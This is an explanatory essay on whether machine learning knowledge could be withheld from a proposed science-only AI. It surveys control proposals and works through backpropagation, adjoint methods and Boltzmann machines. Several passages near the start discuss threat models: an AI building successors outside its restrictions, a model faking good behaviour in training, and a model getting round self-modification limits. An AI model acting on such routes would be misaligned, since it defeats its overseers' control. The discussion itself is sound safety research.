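# Whether machine learning knowledge can be separated from statistics, optimization and applied mathematics

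## Why withhold machine learning from a science-only AI, and what there is to withhold

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people get a program to perform a task by adjusting numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, instead of writing rules for the task. Nearly all current AI systems are built this way, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A science-only AI is a proposed kind of system that developers would train for scientific, engineering and mathematical work while deliberately withholding other kinds of knowledge. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI have proposed several versions, hoping to get scientific results without building a machine that can manipulate people or evade its restrictions.

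Knowledge of machine learning is one candidate for withholding. A system that can do machine learning research can help build a better version of itself, or a successor without its restrictions, and a system that knows nothing of the subject presumably can't. But machine learning draws mostly on calculus, probability, statistics and linear algebra, which chemistry and structural engineering also use. Whether anyone could remove machine learning knowledge and leave these other subjects intact depends partly on technique and partly on what counts as machine learning knowledge.

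### The proposals

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers train the model purely on abstract problems from those fields. They also use transparency tools, meaning methods for working out from a model's internals what it is computing, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside those problems. Hubinger wanted to keep the model from learning about people, because without a detailed picture of human behaviour it would have much less to work with if it ever started deceiving its operators. He thought such a model could still be very valuable, since protein folding and nanotechnology are purely STEM problems.

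He then pointed out a flaw in the design, which is that a model that only considers things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. Hubinger was unsure what to do about this and offered two options. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for the best action, or they could allow only searches that ignore the later effects of the output. Both options restrict how the model thinks without removing any of its knowledge. He did not list machine learning among the things he wanted to keep out. On a plain reading it belongs inside the sandbox, because designing a learning algorithm is an abstract problem in engineering and mathematics. Withholding it would be a further fix that Hubinger did not propose.

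His motive for excluding people came from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main argument is about auditing. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and human inspectors like the result. If the AI contains a good model of human judgement, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to the inspectors. If the AI models only transit, the inspectors' approval is better evidence that the design is good. They also worried that a bug in a system that represents human preferences could produce worse outcomes than a bug in a system that only solves puzzles. They don't discuss withholding machine learning, but one difficulty they raise also applies to it, since even a highly abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. A physics curriculum carries far more information about machine learning than a puzzle does about its designer's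 psychology, because physics and machine learning share whole equations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's design in Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* restricts what the AI does but not what it knows. The builders assemble the first very powerful AI from algorithms that people already understand, and their advantage might come from running it on a very large computing cluster. They monitor it continuously and do not let it modify itself extensively. Yudkowsky warned that intending to build such a system isn't enough to get one. Humans cannot rewire their own brains, yet they invented calculators to do arithmetic in a way brains don't. An AI that cannot change its own code might similarly build tools to get around that limit.

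A commenter on the page sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. The commenter argues that people already do AI work with powerful computational tools, that these tools will improve, and that at some point human involvement will stop helping. The commenter also argues that if an AI designs a badly controlled successor of its own accord, control had already failed before the successor existed. Yudkowsky answered that he cares about whether people still understand the algorithms. He granted that a neural network in training can be described as "improving itself", but said the training doesn't change the algorithm so much that nobody knows what is going on.

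That answer may well save his category, but it is less help to anyone who hopes to enforce it. If self-improvement is ordinary AI engineering that an AI applies to itself, then enforcing a ban on it requires monitoring what the system does. The obvious alternative is to withhold the engineering competence. The known-algorithm page doesn't propose this, although its argument leads there.

Two other proposals come closer to it. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagined using an advanced AI to produce the most compact program that can still learn (MDL stands for minimum description length), and then teaching copies of that program narrow specialties from audited material. He called the control of inputs "knowledge metering". On his account, it works because so much knowledge is contingent. A learner that lacks the relevant facts can't work out the vocabulary of Chinese, or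 the parts of chemistry that depend on the mass of the electron, by reasoning alone. The compact learner would presumably keep the formal sciences, however, which Drexler lists as mathematics, computer sciences, logic, statistics and systems science. His method therefore can't remove the raw material of machine learning, because a learner needs it in order to learn. He also warned that someone who meters knowledge has to consider what the system could infer as well as what it was told, and that this may be extraordinarily hard to judge for informal knowledge of the world.

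*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* is the only proposal here that explicitly names machine learning as a subject to withhold. It recommends removing machine learning preprints and the main forums on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) from the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The reason has more to do with deception than with self-improvement. To fake good behaviour during training, a model needs to know how training works, something about its own architecture, and what its overseers look for. The post describes this knowledge as "almost certainly, not derivable from scratch".

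That is convincing for some items on the list. Nobody can deduce from first principles which tests a particular company runs on its models. But the list also includes how training by SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure) works, which is mathematics that a good student could reconstruct in an afternoon. The post treats the two kinds of item alike. It considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might infer enough of the missing material to make the removal pointless, and replies that nobody knows this yet and that trying has little downside. It also concedes that removing the preprints might hurt general ability, and would accept that loss.

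The motive for withholding machine learning is also open to doubt. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that AI systems may become able to do cutting-edge machine learning research and still have reasons not to improve themselves. An AI that builds a more capable system without a reliable way to align it risks creating a powerful competitor, which is the same risk humans run. If this is right, runaway self-improvement is less likely than many people assume. The argument is less reassuring when an AI does research at a company's request, because the company supplies the incentive.

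Developers who withheld machine learning from an AI would give up a good deal of help with their own AI research. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate is that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of help from AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic itself says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). METR also judged that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

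A science-only AI without machine learning knowledge would do none of this work. It might also be a poorer scientist, because researchers now use machine learning as a tool. Hubinger's own examples of STEM problems where machine learning had already made progress were theorem proving and protein folding.

### Three layers

Machine learning knowledge is whatever someone must know to build and train a learning system. It divides fairly naturally into three layers.

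*General tools* are the calculus, probability, statistics, linear algebra and numerical optimization used throughout science. Numerical optimization uses repeated calculation to find the values that make a quantity as small or as large as possible.

*Assembled methods* are procedures built from general tools to make a system learn. One example is backpropagation, which computes how each adjustable number in a network affects the network's error. Another is the diffusion model, which generates images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise.

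*Training recipes* are the choices of design, size, data and settings that make a large model train well. Developers find them mostly by experiment. The recipes include scaling laws, formulas for predicting a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data.

The proposals above rarely specify which layer they would withhold. The choice matters because a system without general tools couldn't do physics, whereas one without training recipes might do it almost as well. By Drexler's test, recipes also look more like vocabulary than mathematics, since they depend on particular hardware and data and on the outcomes of particular runs. If that holds up, they are the easiest layer to withhold and the hardest to infer.

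AI companies already withhold knowledge of this sort from one another. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown talks about "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally capable model with less computing. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing needed to a quarter. Outsiders can't tell how many of these discoveries are recipes and how many are new methods. Either way, Anthropic thinks rivals would have trouble replicating the advantage they bring, even though those rivals already know the calculus.

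### A spring and a neuron

The case for general tools being inseparable from machine learning is easiest to see in an example small enough to do by hand. Hang loads from a spring and measure how far it stretches. If x is the load in kilograms and y the stretch in centimetres, an ideal spring obeys

y = wx

where w says how soft the spring is. Suppose a load of 1 kg stretches it by 2 cm and a load of 2 kg by 4 cm, so that the data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The task is to find w. In this little model w is the only *parameter*, which is the name for a number that the fitting procedure may adjust.

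To fit w, one needs a measure of how wrong any given value is. This is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the data. A common choice is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = (5/2)(w − 2)²

Plotted against w, the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 2. *Gradient descent* finds the bottom by repeatedly moving w a small step against the slope. Calculus gives the slope at any point:

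dL/dw = 1·(w − 2) + 2·(2w − 4) = 5(w − 2)

With a step size of 0.1, each move follows the rule new w = w − 0.1 × 5(w − 2). Starting from w = 0, the first few moves go like this.

| Moves made | w | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −1.25 | about 0.156 |

Every move halves the remaining distance to 2, so after k moves w = 2 − 2(½)ᵏ, which approaches 2 as k grows. An engineer with only two measurements would skip the descent and set the slope to zero, which gives w = (1·2 + 2·4)/(1² + 2²) = 2. This is the least-squares formula taught in introductory statistics courses. Descent is useful when the model has many parameters and no such formula exists, which happens in geophysics and structural design as well as in AI.

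A *neural network* is a large formula built from simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the parameters, also called weights) and adds up the results. It usually then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The simplest unit is a single linear neuron, which has one input x, one weight w and no nonlinear function, so its output is wx.

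We can train this neuron on the same two points, starting from w = 0. It outputs 0 both times, where the data have 2 and 4, so its errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives −2 and −8, which add up to −10. Subtracting a tenth of that from w raises w to 1, and the next two rounds give 1.5 and 1.75. These numbers match the spring's because the computation is the same. A machine learning engineer calls w a weight, 0.1 the learning rate and the procedure training, while a physicist calls w the compliance and the procedure a fit. Anyone who teaches a system one of these can withhold only the vocabulary of the other.

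The continuity extends beyond one neuron. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) describes the older practice of machine learning as giving a model weights and finding the best values for them, "from linear models through to neural networks". It also lists what developers mostly held fixed while the weights changed: the architecture, the data, the objective function, the update rule and the code. The spring example has all of these, though they are so simple that choosing them goes unnoticed. Its architecture is y = wx, its data are two points, its objective is L and its update rule is gradient descent.

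Much of the difficulty in training a large network lies in those choices, and the step size matters even in the spring example. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 takes w to 2 in a single step. At 0.4, w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. At 0.5, it goes from 0 to 5 to −2.5 and keeps moving further from 2. The two data points are enough to calculate that the spring's step size must stay below 0.4. Nobody has so simple a calculation for a network with billions of weights, so developers choose the step size largely by trial. A good step size for a particular large model therefore belongs to the training recipes, even though the concept of a step size belongs to the general tools.

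The example shows only that the training rule for the simplest learning system is identical to a standard method of data analysis. It doesn't show how much someone has to add to get from one neuron to a useful network, where nonlinear functions and many layers make the gradients laborious to compute.

### What to ask of each item

Three questions help to decide which side of a boundary a given piece of knowledge falls on.

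1. Can someone state it fully without using any machine learning terms? If so, a filter that looks for the terms will miss it.
2. Would science lose something it uses if developers denied the system this item? That is the price of withholding it.
3. What would rebuilding it take, starting from the knowledge that was left? An item that the system can derive in a page gives little protection, however thoroughly someone has removed it. One that takes thousands of expensive training runs to rediscover gives a lot.

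Gradient descent on the spring does about as badly as possible on all three. It needs no machine learning vocabulary, any laboratory that calibrates instruments uses something like it, and someone could rebuild it from the definition of a slope and the idea of moving downhill.

But if some other item works, there is a conceptual boundary, meaning a rule that sorts knowledge into machine learning and everything else without too many absurd results. A practical boundary also requires that an actual trained model lack the machine learning knowledge and continue to lack it. Hubinger makes the same distinction between theory and practice about a different pair of ideas. He writes that it is an open question whether one can sensibly distinguish a model that optimizes from one that merely predicts, and that even if one can in theory, the available transparency tools have to be good enough to detect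 the difference in time.

A company can also draw a workable boundary without any principle behind it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the document that describes the model's abilities and risks), quoted by Willison, Anthropic announced limits on the model's help with "frontier LLM development", where LLM means large language model. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. The company's stated reason, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was a concern about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and leave the vast majority of coding work unaffected. Users could not see the limits at first, but after an outcry the company decided to make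 them visible (Fortune, 2026).

That line is close to the training recipes and far from the general tools, and 0.03% is a small loss. But it applies to requests, so the model still has the knowledge and Anthropic's safeguards restrict its use. A science-only AI in the strict sense would have to lack the knowledge, either through data filtering, which removes the material from the training text beforehand, or through unlearning, which trains a finished model further until it loses the material. It would also have to remain without that knowledge after long stretches of work in mathematics and physics, with every general tool available.

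## Backpropagation and the adjoint method of control engineering and weather forecasting

The spring and the single neuron each had one adjustable number, and a line of calculus gave its slope. Networks with many layers are harder, because a weight in an early layer affects the error only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights at once, and almost all large neural networks are trained with it. Control engineers and weather forecasters use the same calculation and call it the adjoint method. The engineers had it about twenty-five years before it became common to train layered networks.

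### The calculation

Take any process that moves in steps. Its state at step k is a list of numbers x(k), and each step computes the next state from the current one and some adjustable numbers p(k):

x(k+1) = f(x(k), p(k)), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

A cost J depends on the final state x(N), and the task is to find the derivative of J with respect to every adjustable number. The obvious way is to change one number slightly, rerun the whole process, record how much J changes, and then do the same for each of the other numbers.

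The adjoint method starts from a different quantity, which is how much J would change if someone nudged the state itself at step k. Call this sensitivity λ(k). At the last step it comes straight from the cost:

λ(N) = ∂J/∂x(N)

Further back, a nudge to x(k) can reach J only through x(k+1). The chain rule therefore gives each sensitivity from the one after it:

λ(k) = A(k)ᵀ λ(k+1), where A(k) = ∂x(k+1)/∂x(k)

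A(k) is a table of derivatives, with a row for each number in the new state and a column for each number in the old one. The raised T (for transpose) swaps rows and columns, so that the calculation runs from effects back to causes. One more multiplication turns the sensitivities into slopes:

∂J/∂p(k) = B(k)ᵀ λ(k+1), where B(k) = ∂x(k+1)/∂p(k)

*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of physics simulators that supply derivatives, gives the same equations with an extra term for loss that accumulates over the trajectory.

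A two-step example with one number at each step shows how the method works. The forward run starts from x0 = 1. The first step multiplies by 2 and the second by 3, so x1 = 2 and x2 = 6. The target is 5 and the cost is half the squared error, ½(6 − 5)² = ½. Going backward, λ2 = 6 − 5 = 1, and λ1 = 3 × 1 = 3 because the second step multiplies by 3. The second factor multiplied x1, so the slope of the cost with respect to that factor is 2 × 1 = 2. The first factor multiplied x0, so its slope is 1 × 3 = 3. Recomputing the cost directly confirms the second slope, since raising the first factor from 2 to 2.01 raises the cost from 0.5 to about 0.53, an increase roughly three times the change in the factor.

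| Quantity | Value | As a weather forecast | As a two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 1 | today's state | the input |
| Factors | 2, 3 | growth on the first and second day | weights of the first and second layer |
| x2 | 6 | the forecast for day two | the output |
| Target | 5 | the measurement on day two | the correct answer |
| λ2, λ1 | 1, 3 | adjoint variables | backpropagated errors |
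| Slopes for the first and second factor | 3, 2 | sensitivity to the growth factors | gradients of the weights |

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights to 1.7 and 2.8. The output becomes 4.76 and the cost drops from 0.5 to about 0.03. A practical network also applies a nonlinear function in each layer, whose slope enters A(k) and B(k), but the procedure stays the same. One more backward step gives λ0 = 2 × 3 = 6, the slope of the cost with respect to the starting state. Someone training a network usually ignores this number because the input is given. A forecaster wants it more than any of the others, because the starting state is today's weather, which nobody knows exactly.

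The backward sweep is hardly worth using for two factors, but for a million it is still a single sweep, while the nudging approach takes at least a million extra runs. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, calls this the cheap gradient principle. He quotes a 1982 remark by the optimization specialist Philip Wolfe that people wrongly expect a function of n variables together with its gradient to take n + 1 times as much computation as the function alone, when the usual ratio is 1.5. The drawback is memory use, because the backward sweep needs the intermediate values in reverse order, and the computer must store them or recompute them.

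With automatic differentiation, programmers no longer have to derive the tables by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that the method applies the chain rule systematically to the elementary operations a program executes. Forward mode computes derivatives as the program runs. Reverse mode, which people who train networks call backpropagation, computes them afterwards by working backwards through the operations.

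### Fitting the atmosphere

A weather model has to start from the present state of the atmosphere, which no set of instruments measures completely. Four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var, estimates that state by fitting the model to measurements scattered over a window of time (the fourth dimension). Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, a study with the forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), set out its cost function. Leaving out the network they add to it, one can write it as

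J(x0) = ½‖x0 − previous estimate‖² + ½ Σ ‖measurements(k) − model(k, x0)‖²

The weights inside each ‖…‖ depend on how reliable the forecasters believe the estimate or the instruments to be. If the errors follow bell curves, the x0 that minimizes J is the most probable starting state given the observations, so the method belongs to Bayesian statistics as well as control theory.

In the small example, suppose that the previous estimate of x0 was 1, that a measurement two steps later came out at 5, and that both deserve equal trust. Then

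J(x0) = ½(x0 − 1)² + ½(6x0 − 5)²

At x0 = 1 the first term has zero slope, so the total slope is 6, which is λ0 again. The minimum is at x0 = 31/37, or about 0.84, and starting from that value the model predicts about 5.03. A forecasting centre has far too many unknowns to solve for the minimum directly, so it runs the model forward, compares its output with the measurements, runs the adjoint backward, corrects x0, and repeats.

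Several papers prove or state that the adjoint method is equivalent to backpropagation. *Learning 4DVAR inversion directly from observations* (2022) derives the gradient of the 4D-Var cost and describes the mechanism as "equivalent to the back-propagation algorithm used to train neural networks". *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) starts from the adjoint method instead. It writes the layers of a network as equations that the states must satisfy, applies the adjoint method to them, and obtains reverse-mode differentiation along with a proof that it is correct. An appendix to *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (2026) contains a similar proof.

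The match is exact only if the engineer differentiates the steps that the computer takes. Shu and colleagues point out that one can also derive an adjoint from the continuous equations of motion and break it into steps afterwards, and that the result need not equal the derivative of the program. Some early work in control theory used this continuous approach. The discrepancy matters little for deciding what to withhold, since anyone who has the continuous version can get the discrete one by applying the same method to discrete steps.

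Farchi and colleagues took the equivalence further by using 4D-Var to train a neural network. The network computes a small correction inside ECMWF's physical model, and its weights are estimated from observations. The original form of the method estimates the weights together with the starting state. Their simplified form takes the starting state from an earlier analysis and estimates only the weights. They remark that the methods don't depend on the form of the correction and could even train a model with no physics in it.

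The meteorologists first processed the windows in chronological order. Errors fell by more than 10 percent in some cases during the training period, but the gains did not carry over to new dates. They then processed the windows in random order and averaged the corrections over several at a time, as people do when training neural networks, and forecasts for unseen periods improved consistently. They already had the algorithm and borrowed something closer to a training recipe from machine learning.

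### Who found it, and for what

Henry Kelley, an engineer at the aircraft maker Grumman, published gradient formulas for optimal flight paths in 1960. Arthur Bryson developed similar ones at about the same time. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that training a neural network is a standard optimal control problem if all the training examples are joined into a single large network. According to Dreyfus, neural-network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley-Bryson formulas, and their papers usually give a chain-rule derivation that he had published in 1962. Dreyfus had a personal stake in this account, but *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) also credits the control theorists, and traces the essence of the method to the maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin.

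The others had different aims. By Griewank's account, Gerardi Ostrowski found the reverse mode in the mid-1960s while working on models of chemical processes, and Hachtel and colleagues used it in the same decade to optimize electronic circuits. Seppo Linnainmaa, then a student in Helsinki, said the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He wanted to know how much the small rounding errors in a long computation affect the final result, which is what λ(k) measures. In the example, rounding x1 up by 0.001 raises the cost by about 0.003. He didn't present the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little notice.

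Bernt Speelpenning arrived at reverse-mode differentiation in 1980 through compiler design and wrote the first program that performed it automatically. Andreas Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

Paul Werbos had neural networks in mind from early on, though he first published backpropagation as a forecasting tool. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*, Werbos (1988) dates his general version to 1974 and traces its roots to numerical analysis and statistics. Its first application was a model that predicted nationalism. The version that caught on came from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), whose *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* presented it as a new learning procedure for networks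 of neuron-like units. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had each described something similar in 1985.

Le Cun then gave the derivation that makes the connection to control theory plainest. In 1988 Le Cun, in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation*, treated each layer as a constraint and attached a multiplier to it, following a method that Joseph-Louis Lagrange devised for mechanics. For the two-layer example, with weights w1 and w2 and multipliers b1 and b2, one can write

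L = ½(x2 − 5)² − b1(x1 − w1·x0) − b2(x2 − w2·x1)

Setting the derivatives of L with respect to b1 and b2 to zero recovers the equations of the forward run. Doing the same for x2 and x1 gives b2 = x2 − 5 = 1 and b1 = w2·b2 = 3, so the multipliers are the backward sensitivities. The derivatives with respect to the weights are then b1·x0 = 3 and b2·x1 = 2, as before. Le Cun acknowledged that control theorists had used the method long before, but concluded, "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm".

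### Why layered networks came so much later

This history is good evidence that a capable system would rediscover the method if someone removed its knowledge of it. The people who found it worked on aircraft, chemical plants, circuits and rounding errors. They all knew the chain rule and had a reason to compute many sensitivities at once, and the same would be true of a science-only AI.

The inventions weren't all independent, however. Werbos cited work in control theory. He also claimed that his idea had reached the 1986 group by word of mouth, which Rumelhart flatly denied in an interview with the sociologist Mikel Olazaran. A list of inventors also leaves out the people who looked for a method and didn't find one. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that neural-network researchers in the early 1960s tried to train networks with several layers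 and had little success. They knew calculus and were familiar with gradient methods.

Part of the early network researchers' trouble was that their units switched from off to on at a threshold. The output of such a unit is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a small change to a weight usually changes nothing. The slope is then zero, and the backward sweep passes back only zeros. Control engineers had the backward sweep but no interest in layered networks, and it would have been useless on the threshold units that network researchers were using. The 1986 network used a smooth S-shaped curve instead, which has a slope everywhere.

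Werbos had put the pieces together by about 1971, but he had trouble convincing others of the method's value. Olazaran interviewed him and Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher whose 1969 book with Seymour Papert had been pessimistic about layered networks. Both recalled Werbos bringing Minsky the idea. By Werbos's account, Minsky objected that everybody knew neurons were on-off devices. Minsky told Olazaran that he had thought the method impractical because it converged slowly and such procedures usually got stuck at a local minimum, a low point that isn't the lowest. Werbos's thesis committee at Harvard eventually agreed that the method would work, but did not consider it enough for a doctorate.

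Whether computers were good enough is disputed. Minsky said that in 1970 they were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert said that the famous demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was belittling the new work, but his point about the size of the experiments is easy to believe, and it means that computing power didn't prevent a first demonstration. He also complained that success on such small problems gave no reason to expect success on large ones. This was fair at the time, and answering it took much larger data sets and faster machines.

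The twenty-five-year gap is weak evidence of how long it takes to rebuild backpropagation. For most of that time, the people who had the equations were not trying to train a network. The main exception was Werbos, a graduate student who derived backpropagation within a few years. A science-only AI might also lack that aim, which would delay it somewhat, but anyone who asked it to fit a very flexible formula to a large set of measurements would supply most of the aim. Minsky's doubts would not delay it for long either, because one sentence in its training text reporting that large layered networks do learn would settle the question, which Werbos could not.

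### What science would lose without it

A developer could accept the risk of rebuilding and still try to leave the method out. This would mainly harm work on inverse problems, in which scientists know the outcome and want the causes. *A matrix-free, differentiable PyTorch solver for phase-field fracture* (2026) compares two ways to find the slopes for k unknown properties in simulations of cracking material. Nudging each property up and down takes 2k simulations, while reverse mode takes one forward pass and one backward pass. If a simulation ran for an hour and had a million unknowns, the first method would need about 228 years of computing.

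According to *End-to-end Differentiable Calibration and Reconstruction for Optical Particle Detectors* (2026), nudging takes so much computation that particle physics experiments calibrate the properties of their detectors one at a time, even though the effects of some properties are hard to separate. With reverse mode, they can fit the properties at the same time.

The evidence from accelerator design is more mixed. *Differentiable simulations for particle tracking in accelerators* (2025) found that reverse mode was almost always faster than nudging, by margins from slight to several orders of magnitude. Where nudging was faster, forward mode was faster still. The paper's gradient-based optimizer was also faster than a common gradient-free one and reached a better result.

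Correct gradients don't always help. Shu and colleagues review cases in which gradient-free methods do better, particularly where objects collide and the motion changes abruptly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that a gradient describes the simulator, so it may mean little if the simulator is wrong. A science-only AI without reverse mode could still do a good deal of physics, especially with few unknowns, but it would be badly handicapped at recovering a whole map of material properties or at 4D-Var.

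Allowing only forward mode would be a weak compromise, even though it handles a few unknowns well and nobody trains large networks with it. The two modes multiply the same tables of derivatives and differ only in which end they start from, so a system that understood forward mode would only have to regroup the multiplications to get backpropagation.

The literature of these sciences is also hard to separate from machine learning. Farchi and colleagues report that weather models trained on decades of past data now match or surpass physical models on many measures, and that ECMWF has run one operationally since 2025. A system trained on current meteorology literature would therefore routinely encounter material on training neural networks.

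The software also overlaps. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) recommends wrapping ordinary codes for soil consolidation and seepage in the machine learning libraries JAX or PyTorch to get their gradients. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) did the same for data assimilation on small test systems, which avoided writing an adjoint model by hand. A developer could let a science-only AI call such a library without explaining how it works, but the same library will also compute gradients for a neural network, so the AI wouldn't need to reinvent backpropagation.

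## Boltzmann machines and diffusion models, two learning methods from statistical physics

Backpropagation only computes slopes, which other sciences also needed. Boltzmann machines and diffusion models are methods for learning from examples and then producing new ones that resemble them, but most of their equations come from statistical physics, which studies the collective behaviour of systems with many similar parts, such as the atoms of a magnet. People argued publicly about these origins in physics in 2024, when the Nobel Prize in Physics went to two pioneers of neural networks.

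### From a magnet to a memory

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. Each atom i has a spin s(i) that points up (+1) or down (−1), and each pair of atoms has a coupling J(i,j) that says how strongly the two prefer to point the same way. Leaving out external magnetic fields, the energy of a configuration is

E = −Σ J(i,j) s(i) s(j)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Spins joined by a positive coupling lower the energy when they agree. But heat keeps flipping spins at random, so the magnet wanders among configurations instead of staying in the lowest one. Its probability of being in any particular configuration is

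P = e^(−E) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution, named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Dividing by Z, the sum of e^(−E) over all possible configurations, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The couplings include the effect of temperature, since a hot magnet behaves like a cold one with weaker couplings.

Physicists usually start from the couplings between spins and calculate how the spins behave. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, chose the couplings so that the configurations of lowest energy would be patterns he wanted a network to store. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), he drew on his knowledge of magnetic materials, whose neighbouring spins affect each other. His network had 30 nodes and 435 connections. He also tried 100 nodes, but his computer could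 not handle that many.

Suppose a Hopfield network of three units has to remember the pattern (+1, +1, −1). The usual rule, which *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* describes, raises the coupling between two units if they agree in the pattern and lowers it if they differ. That gives J(1,2) = 1, J(1,3) = −1 and J(2,3) = −1, and the stored pattern has energy −3. A damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1), has energy +1. Flipping its second unit lowers the energy to −3 and restores the pattern, while flipping either of the others leaves the energy at +1. Hopfield compared the process to a ball rolling into the nearest valley.

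A memory should stop in the nearest valley, but a network looking for the best interpretation of a picture may need to leave a shallow valley for a deeper one. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, therefore put the heat back in. They adapted an algorithm that Metropolis and colleagues had introduced in 1953 to study thermodynamic systems. Each of their units is on or off, and it switches on with probability

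1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is the energy the network saves by having the unit on, and T acts as a temperature. A particle with two energy states obeys the same rule. Left to run for long enough, the network visits its configurations as often as the Boltzmann distribution predicts, which is why the authors called it a Boltzmann machine.

### A rule for the couplings

The next step is to find couplings that make the network produce configurations like those in a set of data. A natural aim is to make the data as probable as possible. Let D(i,j) be the average of s(i)s(j) in the data, which is the correlation between two spins when each points up half the time. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data is then

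L = Σ J(i,j) D(i,j) − ln Z

To find out how L changes with one coupling, differentiate it. The first term gives D(i,j). The second gives

∂ ln Z / ∂J(i,j) = (1/Z) Σ s(i) s(j) e^(−E) = M(i,j)

where this sum runs over all configurations and M(i,j) is the same average taken in the model. The slope of L is therefore D(i,j) − M(i,j), and the learning rule is to change each coupling in proportion to the correlation in the data minus the correlation in the model.

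Take two spins that agree in three observations out of four. Their product is +1 three times and −1 once, so the correlation in the data is 0.5. In the model, the two configurations in which the spins agree each have weight e^J, and the two in which they differ each have weight e^(−J). The model's correlation is

(e^J − e^(−J)) / (e^J + e^(−J)) = tanh J

With a step size of 1, each move adds 0.5 − tanh J to the coupling.

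| Moves made | J | Correlation in the model | Data minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.491 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.546 | 0.498 | 0.002 |

J approaches 0.549, where tanh J is 0.5. As with the spring, a problem this small can be solved directly, without iteration. Agreement is three times as common as disagreement, so e^(2J) = 3 and J = ½ ln 3.

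The derivation uses only standard statistical physics, since physicists routinely differentiate ln Z to get averages. They call the task of finding couplings from observed spins the inverse Ising problem. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017) derive the rule in the same way in their physics review, *Inverse statistical problems*, and call it "Boltzmann machine learning". They also point out that the Boltzmann distribution with pairwise couplings is the least biased distribution with given averages and correlations. A statistician could therefore arrive at the same model without knowing about magnets.

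Ackley and his co-authors added *hidden units*, which have no counterpart in the data. Pairwise couplings cannot enforce every regularity among the visible units, such as a requirement that an even number of three units be on. A hidden unit coupled to all three can help represent such a pattern. The rule stays the same, except that measuring the data side requires holding the visible units at an example while the hidden ones settle. Because the units are on or off instead of up or down, the rule compares how often two units are on together.

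This offers a way around one obstacle that held up layered networks in the 1960s. A threshold unit gives a learning rule no slope to follow, but the probability that a noisy unit is on changes smoothly with its inputs. Hinton's article *Boltzmann Machines* notes that the rule removes the need to propagate error derivatives, which backpropagation requires. A developer who managed to remove knowledge of backpropagation from a system would still leave it a way to train hidden units, because the physics books in its training data would describe one.

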